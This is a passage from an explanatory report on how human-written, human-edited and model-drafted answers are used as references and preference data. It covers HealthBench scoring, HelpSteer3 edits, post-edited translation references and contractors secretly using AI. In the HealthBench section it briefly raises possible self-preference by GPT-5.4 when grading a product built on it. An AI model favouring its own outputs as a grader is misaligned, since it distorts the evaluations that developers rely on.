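| Doctor alone | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 alone | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5's draft, revised by a doctor | 4.0 | 4.3 |

The revised answers were about twice as long as GPT-5's own, but adjusting for length hardly changed the differences. The doctors also had detailed instructions about what each answer should cover, whereas GPT-5 apparently had only a general prompt, so some of the gain may come from the instructions. Different doctors wrote the unaided and revised answers, and the study didn't test whether doctors' drafts also improve when another doctor revises them, as they may.

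### HealthBench Professional

For HealthBench Professional, a harder test based on clinicians' own conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI collected human answers written without model drafts. According to OpenMFM's summary of the benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), OpenAI gave each of the 525 tasks to a doctor with relevant specialist knowledge. The doctors had unlimited time and could use the internet and medical databases, but no AI tools. This measures unaided expertise better than a quick reply would, but does not measure how well doctors edit model drafts.

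The scoring also penalizes length, because length can influence automated grading, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes. An answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Setting GPT-5.4 to write at medium instead of low length added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points. For answers already over 2,000 characters, the penalty for that much added text is 3.8 points, nearly all of the gain.

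| Task | Doctors | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a patient's care | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians is a product that runs on GPT-5.4. In writing and research, the doctors nearly matched GPT-5.4 alone, so most of the product's lead over them comes from what the product adds to the model. The product scored 30 points higher than GPT-5.4 alone in writing, probably because of instructions, tools or formatting more than medical knowledge. A doctor who didn't know what kind of document the grading favored would lose the same points. GPT-5.4 also did the grading, so self-preference may play a part. The product and the doctors tied on difficult cases from ordinary use, as opposed to deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

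Doctors wrote the criteria, but medical knowledge doesn't guarantee good measurement. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five models look for flaws in the 1,135 criteria. By majority vote, the models judged that 55.9% graded the wrong thing or were too rigid, which could make a doctor lose points for a sound alternative. This figure is rough because the models often disagreed about which criteria were flawed.

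Dixit and Hosseini also tested a flaw in the grading criteria. Some criteria give full marks for mentioning at least one item on a list, and others give marks only for mentioning every item. Dixit and Hosseini split both kinds into a separate criterion for each item and graded the same answers again. Six models' average scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but their ranking stayed the same. The doctors' answers were not regraded. A short answer that names one correct item would probably lose more from splitting the first kind of criterion than a model's long list would.

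### Human edits in preference data

Editing can also produce preference pairs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators chose the better of two model answers and, for some prompts, then improved it. This produced a ranking with the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third, which gives three pairs instead of one. Meta used these rankings to train a reward model.

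Annotators could edit an answer themselves or give the model feedback and have it write the new version, so an "edited" answer was not always a person's text. The second method is a critique-and-rewrite pipeline with a human critic. Meta does not report how many answers had an edited version, so the contribution of human writing is unknown.

For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had different people at NVIDIA's data suppliers critique the answers and edit them. Three to five annotators wrote feedback on each answer. They could search the web but not use language models. The team kept the three most similar assessments of each answer and sent them to the editors. It left out answers that most annotators considered perfect, because there was nothing to fix, or useless, because they needed a complete rewrite. The main editing dataset contains 14,461 original answers with their edits.

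In early rounds, many editors changed what they personally thought was wrong instead of following the feedback. These edits shortened answers by an average of 122 characters. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors found it easier to delete text than to write it. Edits that followed the feedback lengthened the same answers by 33 characters. The team had bad edits redone and used each bad edit and its replacement as a preference pair, which teaches a model to prefer edits that follow the feedback.

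They made other pairs in which the bad edit was the unchanged answer, because a model trained to imitate the human edits had often just copied the original. It probably did this because most of the words in a human edit also come from the original.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) presents the dataset with the largest share of expert-written answers. Seven scholars spent about a year collecting questions that models answered in ways that conflicted with a framework based on Islamic ethics and law. In 4,899 of the 5,386 preference pairs, an expert wrote the chosen answer and a model wrote the rejected one.

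The team counted lightly edited model answers as human-written, so the "expert-authored" answers were not all written from scratch. A language model then corrected the grammar and style of the finished answers, and a model also translated them between Arabic and English. The scholars decided what the answers should say, but some of the wording came from models. If the rejected answers did not get the same polish, that is one more consistent difference in favour of the chosen answers.

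The scholars' answers worked well as examples to imitate. Sencar and colleagues added 2,782 of them to about 2.9 million other SFT examples, and three senior scholars preferred the resulting model in 51.3% of judgements, against 14.4% for the original. When the pairs were also added, the judgements split 28.0% to 20.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The pairs may have added little because they mostly reused answers the model had already imitated. The new models also wrote more than twice as many words as the original, and longer answers tended to win, so part of the first result may reflect a preference for length.

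### Translation references that favour the draft

Translators have long made references by post-editing, or correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) describes the risk of reference bias, in which translations are rated higher because they resemble the reference. If the reference began as one system's draft, that system's translations are likely to benefit.

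Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, studied 24,220 passages at Amazon that people had post-edited from an older system's Hindi translations. The final text was closer to the older system's draft in 55.3% of cases and closer to a newer model's translation in 23.7%, with the rest tied. This suggests the editors kept much of the draft's wording. But the study included no translations that people wrote from scratch, which might also have been closer to the older system's formal Hindi.

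The next table shows the results of training the newer model in two ways with post-edited text as the reference. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with the reference. The last column gives the change in the share of translations that passed seven quality checks by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not see the references.

| Training | BLEU | Change in share passing all checks (points) |
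|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | – |
| Imitating the post-edits | 45.8 | +1.8 |
| StalePO | 36.4 | +14.9 |

The best model scored worst against the references. Professional translators who checked a sample confirmed most of its gain (13.8 points), although they also found slightly more accuracy errors. In one case, the company's style guide called for the everyday borrowed word for "enter", but the post-edits used a formal Hindi word, so the correct choice lowered the model's score.

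The old edits were still useful for training. StalePO, the team's method, starts from the APO-down loss, which lowers the probability of both answers in a pair. It adds a penalty for making the model's own original translation less probable and a limit on how far individual token probabilities can move. Plain DPO on the same data lowered the pass rate by 0.4 points.

A golden reference can go out of date when experts edit one model's drafts and developers then use the results to grade its successor. *MMTE* (2024) reduced dependence on a single system by showing editors translations from four systems. A panel of translators then picked the best edited version. This doesn't help if all four translations share an error.

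### Knowing who wrote the answer

A developer who pays for human answers also needs to know that people wrote them. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One of them admitted it and shared a termination letter. Mercor, which hires such contractors, confirmed that it removes people when it establishes that they used AI. The report gives no overall number of firings, but some of the projects involve more than 10,000 contractors.

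Contractors who use a model to write references bring back the circularity that human references are meant to avoid. If a contractor asks ChatGPT about leap years and submits the answer as their own, its wrong date of 1682 can end up in ChatGPT's training data labelled as human-written. The developer may then check that answer less carefully than one labelled as a model's.

Model-written answers are hard to detect. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers may not use AI detectors because the tools are unreliable. Reviewers look instead for repeated words, punctuation typical of models, and work finished suspiciously fast. Suppose a model wrote 100 of 1,000 answers, and reviewers catch 60 of them but also wrongly flag 5% of the 900 human-written ones. They would then flag 105 answers, 45 of them human-written, and leave 40 model-written answers in the data.

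Human authorship doesn't guarantee care either. Another contractor told Cox that they chose between model answers at random or deliberately picked the worse one.

Developers can learn more by recording how each answer was produced than by guessing from the finished text. Sharma and colleagues logged how long each surgeon took and how much of the draft changed. Such a log distinguishes writing, editing and approval, which a label like "human-written" combines, though it can't rule out text copied from another screen. Developers can also measure anchoring by giving some annotators no draft, as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) did in an experiment with suggested labels, and comparing the results. And they can plant a few errors in the drafts. If an editor approves a leap-year answer with the year changed to 1682, the developer has reason to check that editor's other approvals.
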